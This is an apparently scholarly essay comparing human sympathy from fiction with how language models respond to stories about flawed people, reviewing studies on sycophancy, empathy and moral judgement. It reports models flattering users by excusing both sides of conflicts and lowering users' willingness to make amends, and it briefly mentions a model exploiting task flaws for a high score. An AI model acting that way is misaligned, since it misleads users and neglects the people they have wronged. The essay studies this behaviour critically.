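In the 2026 version, Cheng and colleagues added a more direct test of whether a model sides with the user. They took 1,591 posts whose writers had been judged not at fault and had GPT-4o retell each conflict in the first person from the other side. In one pair, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who told her she knew nothing. In the retelling, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say that. A model that judges consistently should excuse at most one of them. On average, the models told both sides they were not at fault in 48 percent of the pairs.

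Some of those double acquittals may be reasonable, because each version gives only one person's account. A wrongdoer's story can leave out the fact that shows he was at fault, and GPT-4o may have softened the stories as it retold them. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week course project, found less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering.

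### Which stage makes assistants lenient?

Researchers have usually blamed sycophancy on the stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Social Sycophancy* found some support for this in three sets of preference data, where the preferred answers to 1,404 personal questions contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones.

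However, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most of the increase comes earlier. They tested three model families whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The table gives the average percentage of socially sycophantic answers, using measures from *ELEPHANT*.

| Model | Base | After example answers | After preference pairs | Final |
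|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Training the models to imitate example answers raised the rate by 27 to 35 points, while training them on preferences changed it by at most 4. Validation and indirectness rose the most, whereas the base models already tended to accept the user's framing. The average excludes the one-word verdicts, so the table shows when the models became comforting and vague but not when they began to excuse wrongdoing.

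Yang and colleagues also tested for a different kind of sycophancy, in which models give up correct answers to mathematical and medical questions when a user objects. The base models did this more often than the same models after training on example answers. This tendency was therefore present before post-training, unlike the habit of reassuring people who ask for advice, which came mainly with post-training.

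Human preferences could still be a cause despite this result. Other language models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so the new models could have picked up human raters' preferences by imitating those answers. Yang and colleagues could not check this because the developers of the leading models don't publish their training data.

### The person who isn't in the conversation

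Excusing the user is generous toward people only if the assistant excuses everyone in the story the same way. Suppose Neil tells an assistant that he took the ring because Carol had refused to lend him money, and it replies that he was under great pressure and did what he had to. The assistant is treating Carol's loss as unimportant and suggesting that her refusal was partly to blame. If Carol described the same events, it might tell her that Neil's conduct was inexcusable. Its judgement of Neil would then depend on who was typing, so it would have no stable attitude toward him.

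An understanding reply would consider both people. It could take the pressure on Neil seriously without accepting his account of Carol, and help him work out what he owes her. This would also be better for Neil if he wants his sister back.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues in 2026 suggest that one-sided replies affect the absent person. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined having written a post whose writer the forum had judged to be at fault. They then read a reply that either affirmed their conduct or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict in their lives for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set to be either sycophantic or not. Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

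| Experiment | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare the sycophantic condition with the other one. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people already had their own view of what had happened, but a 10 percent drop after one short conversation is still notable. Neither a warm tone nor the label significantly changed these two outcomes, so telling users that a reply comes from a machine would probably not protect them. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the model more, which gives developers a commercial reason not to correct the behaviour.

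The experiments measured intentions, and nobody checked whether the participants later apologised. They also compared sycophantic replies with critical ones, so part of the difference may come from the critical replies making people more willing to repair the relationship. An exploratory analysis in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a possible reason for the effect, which is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view.

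## What does reading about flawed people do to human readers?

The hope that flawed characters might make a language model more understanding resembles an older belief about novels. According to that belief, readers who follow Neil from the theft of the ring to his sister's bedside will be fairer to people like him afterwards. Philosophers have long argued about this and psychologists have tested parts of it, but they often use the same words for different things.

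### Sympathy, empathy, understanding and excuse

A reader who sympathizes with Neil is concerned for him and wants his life to go better. A reader who empathizes with him shares some of his feelings, such as his shame. Understanding him means knowing why he took the ring, and excusing him means judging him less to blame for taking it. These responses can occur separately. For example, a detective may understand a thief perfectly without feeling anything for him, and Carol can love her brother and still hold him fully responsible.

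Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), used "sympathy" to mean sharing another person's feelings of any kind. He argued that we can't directly feel what another person feels, so we imagine ourselves in their situation and compare our imagined feeling with the one they show. If the two match, we approve of their feeling as suited to its cause. This ties sympathy to approval more closely than most people would today. But Smith's spectator must also imagine the resentment of anyone who was harmed, and judge impartially. By that standard, a reader who shared Neil's shame but never considered Carol's anger would be a poor judge of either.

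In *Empathy and the Novel* (2007), the literary scholar Suzanne Keen uses "empathy" to mean sharing someone's feeling and "sympathy" to mean having a supportive feeling about that person. Narrative empathy is empathy that comes from reading, watching or hearing a story. Psychologists also use "cognitive empathy" to mean understanding what someone feels, and "theory of mind" or "mentalizing" to mean working out what someone thinks, wants or feels.

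### The case for imperfect characters

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Love's Knowledge* (1990) that good moral judgement depends on noticing details that no general rule would pick out. Novels can train this ability because they follow particular people closely and make readers care what happens to them. Her essay *Equity and Mercy* (1993) applies the idea to wrongdoers. If a judge considers a defendant's life the way a reader considers a character's, the judge may find reasons for a milder sentence in how that person came to commit the crime. The judge can do this without deciding that the crime was acceptable or that the defendant wasn't responsible.

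This is an argument for unidealised characters in particular, because readers get no practice in judging someone who has done wrong from a faultless hero, and very little from a stock villain.

Keen doubts that feeling for characters leads readers to help real people. Fiction may be easy to respond to because a character can't ask for anything, so a reader can weep for Neil and then ignore a man like him outside the station. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that empathy is biased. We feel it more readily for people who are attractive, nearby or like us, and often more for one named victim than for many unnamed ones. He recommends a less personal compassion, guided by reasoning.

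Bloom's objection is about shared feeling, so much of Nussbaum's claim about perception is unaffected. But perception, like shared feeling, can favor some people over others. A novel that describes Neil's every hesitation but treats Carol only as the owner of a ring gives readers practice in noticing him and overlooking her.

### Feeling for someone who is at fault

Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues (1997), in *Empathy and Attitudes*, tested whether feeling empathy for one member of a stigmatised group improves attitudes toward the whole group. By "empathy" they mean warm feelings such as compassion and tenderness, which Keen would call sympathy. They reasoned that listeners who imagined a person's situation would have these feelings and so come to value the person's welfare, and that they would also value the group's welfare if belonging to the group was part of the person's trouble.

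Students at the University of Kansas listened to what they believed was a trial radio programme. Written instructions told half of them to imagine how the speaker felt and the other half to stay objective and detached. In one experiment, 96 women heard an interview with "Julie", a young woman with AIDS. At the end, she explained in one version that she had probably caught the virus in a hospital, and in the other that she had probably caught it through unprotected sex. In a second experiment, 46 students heard "Harold", a homeless man, and then read either that he had lost his job through illness or that he had quit because he was tired of working.

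The table gives average attitudes toward people with AIDS or the homeless, on a scale from 1 to 9. The figures for Julie combine answers to questions about people with AIDS in general and young women with AIDS.

| Speaker | Listeners who stayed objective | Listeners who imagined the speaker's feelings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julie, infected in hospital | 6.36 | 7.11 | 0.75 |
| Julie, infected through unprotected sex | 6.46 | 6.76 | 0.30 |
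| Harold, lost his job through illness | 5.95 | 7.09 | 1.14 |
| Harold, quit his job | 5.93 | 6.41 | 0.48 |

Batson and colleagues conclude that the effect occurs whether or not the speaker is responsible for the situation. Yet in both experiments the improvement was less than half as large when the speaker was responsible. This difference was not statistically reliable, but each average comes from only 10 to 24 people, so the tests could easily have missed a real one.

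Students also seemed able to sympathize with Harold without deciding that he was less to blame for being homeless. Those who read that he had quit rated his responsibility at 7.23 out of 9, compared with 3.17 for the man who had been ill. Imagining his feelings made students feel more warmly toward him but made no detectable difference to these ratings.

The order of the information may have helped. The researchers revealed the speaker's responsibility last because earlier studies had found that people feel much less sympathy if they learn of it first. The police log about Neil begins with the missing ring, while the novelist begins with the hair on Carol's pillow.

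Another comparison suggests that hearing about a person may not be enough to improve attitudes. The researchers gave the attitude questions about AIDS to 22 women who had never heard Julie's interview. They answered about the same as the women who had listened objectively, so the improvement seems to have depended on how people listened. These experiments changed the listeners' instructions but not how the stories were told, so they don't show how well a novelist can get readers to imagine a character's feelings by writing from that character's point of view.

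### A convicted murderer

In the hardest case, 60 students heard an interview with "James", a fictitious prisoner serving a life sentence. After a long feud, his neighbour had set fire to his garage, destroyed his car and laughed at him. James waited on the neighbour's porch that night and shot him four times. In the interview, he says that murder is wrong and that nobody deserves to die like that.

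Students who imagined James's feelings reported more sympathy for him than those who stayed objective. Right afterwards, their attitudes toward convicted murderers averaged 4.48 out of 9, against 4.20 in the objective group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One to two weeks later, a woman telephoned all the students for what she said was a class survey on prison reform. This time Batson and colleagues report averages of 5.42 for the students who had imagined James's feelings and 4.68 for the objective group, a statistically significant difference.

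The researchers suggest that students resisted the influence of their feelings while they were aware of it and stopped resisting later. The telephone result is valuable because the students didn't connect the call with the experiment and so had no reason to please the researchers. But the two questionnaires were different. Half of the laboratory questions concerned blame, punishment or whether murderers are inhuman or deficient. The telephone questions were mostly about prisoners' conditions and rights, and a student could support education for murderers while still blaming them completely. Only one question, about general feelings toward convicted murderers, had the same wording both times, and it showed a significant difference both times, so the effect may have been present from the start.

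The telephone averages also look higher than they should. Students answered from 1 to 5, and the researchers multiplied the answers by 9/5 to compare them with the earlier 1-to-9 scale. This turns the lowest possible answer into 1.8 instead of 1. Converting each answer x to 2x − 1, which matches both ends of the scales, gives averages of 5.02 and 4.20. The objective group's average is then the same as in the laboratory, and only the group that had imagined James's feelings scores higher than it did there.

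### Understanding prisoners better without more compassion

Watching a film can be a more realistic test than being told to imagine someone's feelings. In *Film intervention increases empathic understanding of formerly incarcerated people*, Reddan, Garcia and colleagues (2024) assigned 749 people in the United States to watch *Just Mercy* or one of two other films based on true stories. *Just Mercy* is about men on death row, chiefly Walter McMillian, who spent six years there for a murder he didn't commit. The other films also had underdog heroes but were not about prison.

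Before and after the film, participants watched videos in which former prisoners described emotional events in their lives. The speakers had already rated their own feelings from moment to moment, from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive), and participants guessed these ratings. The researchers measured the error as

error = √(mean of (guess − speaker's rating)²).

If a speaker's ratings were 20, 30 and 70 and a viewer guessed 30, 30 and 50, the error would be about 13. All the speakers had been both prisoners and students, so the researchers could truthfully label each one "formerly incarcerated" or "college student".

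People who had watched *Just Mercy* became better at reading the speakers labelled as former prisoners. The improvement was modest, and the evidence that it depended on the label became borderline when the researchers controlled for viewers' background and politics. Viewers' support for criminal justice reform ended up about 4 points out of 100 higher than in the other groups. Their compassion for the speakers did not increase relative to the other groups, possibly because it was already high.

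By their own reports, these viewers seem to have gained some understanding but not sympathy. But the film is a weak test of how people respond to someone who has done wrong, because its central figure is innocent. Support for the death penalty may have fallen because viewers learned that courts convict innocent people. They could learn this and still judge a guilty man as harshly as before.

### How large is the effect of fiction?

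*Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) combined 371 results from 70 experiments that assigned some people to read fiction. Across all the mental abilities and attitudes measured, the fiction readers' average was 0.14 standard deviations higher than the comparison group's (Hedges' g = 0.14). If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen fiction reader would outscore a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 54 times in 100.

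| Comparison or outcome | g |
|---|---|
| Fiction compared with reading nothing | 0.23 |
| Fiction compared with nonfiction | 0.10 |
| Effect on empathy | 0.16 |
| Effect on mentalizing | 0.15 |
| Effect on judgements of other social groups | 0.14 |
| Effect on moral thinking | 0.08 |
| Published studies | 0.18 |
| Unpublished studies | 0.04 |

The estimates for moral thinking and for judgements of other groups were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for judgements of other groups is the closest to the question of attitudes toward people, and its plausible range, −0.07 to 0.35, includes both slight harm and a useful benefit. The low figure for unpublished studies suggests that the average may be inflated, although other checks for publication bias showed no clear problem.

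An average can also hide opposite effects from different stories. Wimmer and colleagues cite the philosophers Goffin and Friend, who point out that experiments in which one story reduces prejudice don't rule out that other stories increase it.

Most of the experiments used short texts, but Dodell-Feder, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested sustained reading in *The Impact of Fiction Reading on Social Outcomes*. They assigned young adults to spend four weeks reading fiction, reading nonfiction or not reading for pleasure. Both reading groups were to read for 45 minutes a day, five days a week, or 15 hours in all. Among the 210 people with complete results, fiction readers did no better than either of the other groups on theory of mind, empathy or social functioning. Nonfiction readers scored higher on empathy than those who had given up reading for pleasure, even though their texts were about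 subjects such as natural science. The sample was too small to rule out a slight benefit from a month of reading fiction, but a large one looks unlikely.

A newer review, *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction* (Liu, 2026), reports a higher estimate (g = 0.23), but from only 14 results in 12 studies, all published. The studies include both experiments and surveys of people's reading habits. Three of the 14 results come from a single survey of 602 people in China, and one of these is the correlation between moral identity and helpful behaviour, which isn't an effect of reading. The results also vary far more than chance would explain. The review is therefore a poor reason to abandon the lower estimate from 70 experiments.

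### Characters who don't fit a type

Fiction might affect whether readers sort people into types, even if it does little for empathy. Psychological essentialism is the belief that people belong to distinct kinds with a fixed underlying nature, and earlier research has linked it to stereotyping and prejudice. In *Exposure to Literary Fiction Is Associated With Lower Psychological Essentialism*, Castano, Paladino and colleagues (2021) expected literary novels to weaken this belief because their characters are often contradictory and hard to classify. They argue that popular fiction relies more on recognisable types.

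Researchers estimated how much people read by asking them to pick out real authors from a list that also contained false names. In samples of 758 and 243 people, those who recognised more literary authors agreed less with essentialist statements such as "Everyone is either a certain type of person or they are not". Recognising popular authors did not predict lower essentialism, and in one alternative analysis it was associated with slightly higher essentialism. The associations with literary fiction were small but remained after the researchers accounted for education and political views.

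This is the human evidence most directly related to the idea that varied, contradictory characters discourage stereotypes. But Castano and colleagues did not assign the reading, so people who already dislike categorizing others may have chosen novels with characters who are hard to categorize. The researchers also did not measure how contradictory the characters in people's reading were.

Readers may also value a flawed character without liking him much. In *When Good Characters Do Bad Things* (2012), Krakowiak and Oliver gave people stories whose main character was good, bad or morally mixed. Readers liked the mixed character less than the good one but enjoyed the stories about equally. Enjoyment of a story is therefore a poor measure of what a reader thinks of its protagonist, and liking a character doesn't show that the reader approves of what he did. Someone might enjoy Neil's company,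 understand why he went back for the ring, and still think he should confess and pay for it.

The questionnaire about murderers combined several of these responses into one score. Its items covered whether students cared about murderers' troubles, saw murderers as inhuman and thought they deserved the full legal punishment. A higher score could therefore come from more sympathy, a less dehumanising view or a wish for lighter sentences. None of these means approving of what James did, which he himself condemns in the interview.

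## How does a model's response differ from a reader's sympathy?

A reader who sympathizes with Neil may think of him again next week. A language model can retain something of his story if it was trained on it, because training changes the model. If the story appears only in a prompt, it affects only the current response.

### A story in training and a story in a prompt

During training, the model's errors in predicting a story adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. In the simplest version, each step is

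w_new = w_old − η∇L,

where ∇L is the change in the weights that would increase the loss fastest and η sets the size of the step. Every later conversation then uses the new weights, even a conversation about tax.

When a user puts the story in a prompt, the weights w stay the same. The story's effect is the difference between

p(answer | story, question; w) and p(answer | question; w).

That effect ends with the conversation, unless software copies the text into a later prompt or a developer trains on it.

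The experiments below put stories in prompts, so they show how a trained model uses a story, given everything else it has learned. They can't show what training on that story would do. The two effects can be opposite, as in inoculation prompting. A prompt that requests abuse makes a model more abusive while the request is present, but adding that request to abusive training examples makes the model less abusive afterwards than training on the same examples without it. Similarly, a moving story about a thief could make a model lenient for one conversation, while training on the story could mostly teach the model how such stories go.

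A persona vector can detect the same trait whether a prompt or further training produced it. This gives some reason to expect a text to affect a model similarly in a prompt and in training, but it doesn't show that the same text would produce the trait both ways.

### One named child or millions of strangers

People often give more to help one identified person than to help many people described only by statistics, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. In a well-known experiment from 2007, the identified person was Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) tested 16 language models for the same effect in ten experiments totaling 51,955 trials.

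In the first experiment, the prompt stated that the model had earned $5 for a survey and could donate any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. It then either described one child or gave statistics about food shortages affecting millions. On average, the models gave $4.06 in response to the child and $3.79 in response to the statistics. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of the donations gives an effect size d of 0.22. That figure is based only on this experiment's 3,726 trials, and it combines results from models that differed greatly.

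| Model | For the child | For the statistics | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | $1.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | $1.60 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, assistant | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, base model | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −$0.30 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

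The claim that models show twice the human effect is weak. For the human effect, Raiyan cites a 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley that found an effect of about 0.10 when there was a single victim. But a large 2023 replication by Maier, Wong and Feldman found no effect on hypothetical donations, which are the only kind a model can make, and their reanalysis of earlier studies suggested publication bias. The two effect sizes also measure different things, because the human one is divided by the variation among people and the model one by the variation among 16 models and their repeated answers.

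Raiyan concludes from the two Llama 70B models that post-training amplifies the effect, since d rises from 0.47 to 1.38. In dollars, however, the difference grew only from $0.86 to $0.99. Most of the rise in d came from the assistant's answers varying much less (a standard deviation of about $0.72, compared with $1.83 for the base model). The assistant also gave the $5 maximum for the child, so its preference may be stronger than the difference shows. Still, the base model already gave more for the child, which suggests that the preference came largely from pretraining and that post-training made it more consistent. This rests on one pair of models, because in the only other pair the assistant gave $5 whatever it read and the base model seldom gave a usable answer.

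Reasoning doesn't have a simple effect either. The study attributes the reversed results to reasoning and to how developers trained the newest models, but it classifies only DeepSeek-R1 as a reasoning model. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI also trained to reason before answering, favoured the child more than almost any other model.

In a separate experiment, the prompt asked for a particular kind of reasoning.

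| Instruction | For the victim | For the statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step about the situation and the effective use of donations | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings and daily suffering | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning increased the gap, while reasoning about lives saved per dollar removed it. Raiyan suggested that each sympathetic sentence a model writes makes another one more likely, but did not check this against the models' written reasoning. In the 2007 experiments, people who did arithmetic first gave less to the identified child, so a model's prompted reasoning is a poor substitute for human reflection.

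The models also rated how upset or sympathetic they felt. In a statistical analysis, distress ratings accounted for about 27 percent of the effect of describing a victim more fully, and sympathy ratings for about 6 percent. This resembles the finding that distress drives such donations in humans. However, the models stated the donation before giving the ratings, so a high rating may simply be consistent with the amount already stated. Psychologists designed these scales for people who can report feelings, and a model's claim to be upset is only weak evidence of any underlying state. The study is a preprint by a single author and needs independent replication.

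Another of its results is relevant to the three tellings of Neil's story. Changing "a person in need" to a seven-year-old child raised the average donation by $0.38. Adding the child's sex, name and home town then lowered it to $3.27, and a full short narrative brought it back to $3.62. A list of particulars, like the one in the police log, may therefore affect readers differently from a story. Batson and colleagues varied whether a person was responsible for their own trouble, but everyone in these experiments was blameless, including Rokia in every version of her story, so the results don't measure sympathy for someone like Neil.

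### How the telling changes the verdict

People who post their conflicts on Reddit are often partly at fault, so their stories offer a closer comparison. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 posts from the forum where readers vote on who was in the wrong. One model rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four others gave verdicts.

Surface edits, such as adding a comment about the weather, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, which is about how often verdicts changed when the models judged an identical post again. Changing the point of view changed 24.3 percent, mostly from blaming one person to blaming everyone or no one.

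The label "point of view" may be misleading. One of the two rewrites kept the first person and mainly removed the forum's vocabulary, ending with "Am I at fault?" It changed 21.3 percent of verdicts. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3 percent, 6 points more. The instructions also varied with the format. Much of the effect may therefore come from taking the story out of a familiar genre, in which "I" is usually someone asking strangers for a verdict.

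Narrators' statements about themselves also affected the verdicts. Adding that others thought the narrator was wrong raised the share of verdicts against him by 4.3 percentage points. Adding a claim that he had done nothing wrong raised it by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. When a statement of his innocence replaced his closing question, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. A tendency to agree with the user can't explain this switch. The models seem to have treated his confidence as evidence against him, as a human reader might.

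Whether the models were asked for a verdict affected their responses even more than how the story was told. When asked for one, they blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 percent of cases. When given only the story, they did so in 9.2 percent and often offered support and practical advice instead. The size of the drop is uncertain because a second model sorted these replies into verdicts, and human annotators often disagreed about the exact category. Even so, a developer who tests how a model judges Neil may learn little about what it would say to him if he didn't ask for a verdict.

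### Emotions, distractions and past conduct

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotions to 4,678 contested situations, producing sentences such as "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy…" Seven models rated how acceptable each action was from 1 to 7. In most models, positive emotions raised the ratings and negative emotions lowered them. Ratings from Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters moved by +1.21 and −1.15 points, while those from GPT-5.1 moved by only +0.12 and −0.24. The exceptions were remorse, which raised the ratings, and relief, which lowered them.

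Four human annotators rated 100 of the situations, and both kinds of emotion raised their ratings slightly on average. Saim and Jiang take this as a difference between models and people, but four annotators are too few to establish one. The annotators also rated all three versions of each situation, so they may have noticed what had changed and tried to be consistent.

A good judge might reasonably consider the emotions. A reader learns something different about Neil if he took the ring "feeling relief" than if he took it "feeling remorse". But remorse is more relevant to what we think of Neil than to whether the theft was acceptable. A model that rates the theft as more acceptable because he is sorry mistakenly treats a reason to understand him as an excuse for the act. With a single rating scale, we can't tell this mistake from a reasonable change of opinion about Neil.

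Some details should clearly make no difference. For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed an unrelated short text before a moral choice. It might describe a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They calculated the probability of the choice that followed a moral rule as

p(follow) / [p(follow) + p(violate)].

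Unpleasant texts made models less likely to follow the rule, and pleasant ones tended to make them more likely to. The most striking result was a fall of more than 30 percentage points on easy cases in a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. But pleasant and neutral texts also made that model less likely to follow the rule, so part of the fall came from adding any text at all. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered the probability on easy cases by little more than 10 points, even in the most affected model.

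When the models judged other people instead of choosing an action, unpleasant texts made the three smaller models more disapproving, but GPT-4.1 showed no reliable change. Shaw and colleagues compare these shifts to experiments in which smells or noise affected how people behaved. The outcomes are similar, but this doesn't show that a model has moods.

Stories about immoral conduct can have a similar influence. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that placing negative narratives before a moral question made most of the models tested less accurate. Some became more tolerant of mild wrongdoing, while others condemned harmless acts.

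*Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) tested how a person's past affects the choices a model makes on that person's behalf. In one scenario, the model plays Alex, who has received €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. The prompt first describes an unrelated good, neutral or bad act from Alex's past. Good acts generally made models more likely to choose the honest option, while bad acts had little effect. The difference between a good and a bad past ranged from almost nothing to 15.4 percentage points across eight open models of at most 9 billion parameters.

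Alex's character did not entirely explain the effect. When the researchers attributed the past act to someone else, the effect weakened in four models, but the other person's conduct still shifted the choice in three. A good deed in the prompt may influence the choice partly by setting a tone, as the picnic did.

A model's activations can also reflect a history that hardly changes its choices. One OLMo 2 model's activations distinguished good from neutral histories in 75 percent of pairs, but a good history raised its probability of the honest choice by only 0.9 points. La Cava and Tagarelli found that, in seven of the eight models, adding the direction for a good history to the activations changed choices more than the written history did.

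These results suggest that a model playing Neil might act more honestly after reading about his care for Carol, and about the same after reading about the ring. However, each history in the main experiment was good, neutral or bad, and the experiment with several past acts combined good acts only with neutral ones. Neil's past includes both good and bad acts, and the order in which a prompt presents them could matter. The experiment also doesn't show how a model would judge Neil. A model that chooses honestly when playing him might still refuse to recommend him for a flat.

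### Can a model sympathise?

Stories could influence a model in every way described so far without the model sympathizing with anyone. The strongest evidence that something more may be involved comes from studies of models' internal workings. According to Raiyan's summary, Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) identified internal representations of emotions such as fear, distress and calm, and found that these representations affected the model's behaviour, including whether it exploited flaws in a task to get a high score.

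The representations influence what the model does, as well as helping it recognise emotion in a text. Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects. If reading about Neil's shame produces a state in the model that represents his welfare as important and leads the model to help him, a functionalist could call that state sympathy.

The evidence doesn't yet show a state with that role. Exploiting a flawed task concerns the model's own success, so a representation of distress that affects this behavior is closer to a person's worry about an exam than to concern for someone else. Raiyan proposes measuring whether stories about identified victims activate these representations more strongly than statistics do. That would be a start, but researchers would also need to suppress the representations and see whether the model then helped less. They would also need to include stories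 about people who had done wrong, since a model might respond this way to Rokia but not to Neil.

One objection is that sympathy, as Keen defines it, requires feeling. A state could influence a model's behaviour as concern does without the model feeling anything. A functionalist may answer that nothing more is needed once a state has the right causes and effects. No agreed test can settle this dispute for a language model. A model's report that a story touched it is weak evidence, because its training text is full of people saying the same thing.

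Another objection is that a model has nothing at stake. In the donation experiments, the models gave away money they didn't have. But readers of a novel also lose nothing by crying over its hero, and most of us would still say that they sympathize. So sympathy doesn't seem to require giving anything up, though being willing to do so is good evidence of it. The objection is stronger if it is about how we understand others. A reader who imagines being in Neil's place, as Adam Smith's spectator would, can draw on their own experience of shame, or of having a sister they could lose. A model has only descriptions of such things, although people also sympathize with those whose troubles they have never had.

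One could also argue that sympathy requires a lasting relation. Batson's account includes valuing a person's welfare, which should continue after the reader stops reading. An assistant without memory can't remember Neil tomorrow. One with saved notes could ask next month whether he has told Carol about the ring, but the note might be the only reason it asks. This is a good argument against saying that such a system cares about Neil as a friend would, but a weaker one against saying that it has momentary sympathy, since we can feel sympathy for a stranger in the news and forget them by the evening.

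The evidence supports the claim that models have internal states that affect their behaviour in some of the ways emotions do, though it doesn't establish that they feel sympathy for anyone, or that they couldn't. We expect a friend who helps Neil out of sympathy to do so whether he tells his story in the first person or the third. But if a model's verdict changes when someone rewrites his post, one kind answer doesn't reliably predict the next.

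### Does a model notice what matters?

Even a model that feels nothing could have the eye for detail that Nussbaum hoped novels would train, and a warm reply could lack it. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested this ability as part of what they call moral competence. They compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers on five abilities:

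- identifying the morally relevant features of a situation
- weighing how important each one is
- explaining why it gives a reason for or against something
- reaching a coherent judgement
- recognising when more information is needed

The first experiment used short ethical vignettes like those common in earlier research, which make the relevant facts easy to see. The models generally did better than the non-expert participants. For the second, the researchers wrote new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and several of the models did significantly worse than people. The experiments tested models available in 2025, so newer ones may have closed this gap, but the contrast shows why a good score on neat vignettes can't be taken as a sign of competence in messy cases.

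The result also casts doubt on how much the other studies in this section reveal. A scenario about Alex and €30 states everything that matters in a few lines. A person who asks for advice about a brother may mention the milk, the floorboard and a forgotten appointment before getting to the theft, or may leave the theft out. An adviser has to see that the missing ring matters and the brand of milk doesn't, and may need to ask whether Carol knows. A model easily influenced by a foul smell mentioned in the prompt has trouble ignoring irrelevant details. Kilov and colleagues tested whether models can find the relevant ones.

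### Two readings of the same scene

In the scene about Neil, the novelist never says that Carol is having chemotherapy. A reader infers it from the hair on her pillow, and the words "came in for the ring" show that Neil stole from her. Current models can probably make both inferences when asked. It is harder to notice unprompted that the creaking board links the theft to the care. A reader who misses this link still has a touching scene, but little reason to think about what kind of man Neil is.

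Carol's "You're good at that" could refer to the nursing or the stealing. A reader can feel that the remark matters without deciding which she meant. A model can explain both meanings, but if it is asked for a verdict on Neil, it has to make a judgement that the narrator avoided. If it weren't asked for a verdict, its answer might be more patient or just vaguer.

The scene may make a reader feel Neil's shame and hope that Carol forgives him. A model can describe these feelings well and may have internal representations of them, but nobody knows whether it feels anything. A difference in how readers and models assign blame would be easier to test. Batson's students could feel warmly toward Harold, the homeless man, without blaming him less. To find out whether a model's answers can also show concern without reducing blame, researchers would have to ask it separately how important it is that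 things go well for Neil, how much he is to blame and whether the theft was wrong.

Both reader and model may neglect Carol, who gets only one line. A reader can correct for this by imagining the same morning from her bed, and a model can write that version if asked. But if Neil is the user, the model's tendency to side with users biases it further toward his point of view. Readers have loyalties too, but they don't have to reply to Neil. If the prompt instead assigns the model an identity, that identity may also change how strongly it expects someone in another group to feel.

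The reader may later remember Neil when a relative relapses, though the evidence that fiction changes how people judge real groups is weak. If a model is given the scene only in a prompt, it will respond to the next user as it would have before. If training on many such scenes had changed the model, the change would affect every user, including people like Neil and their siblings.
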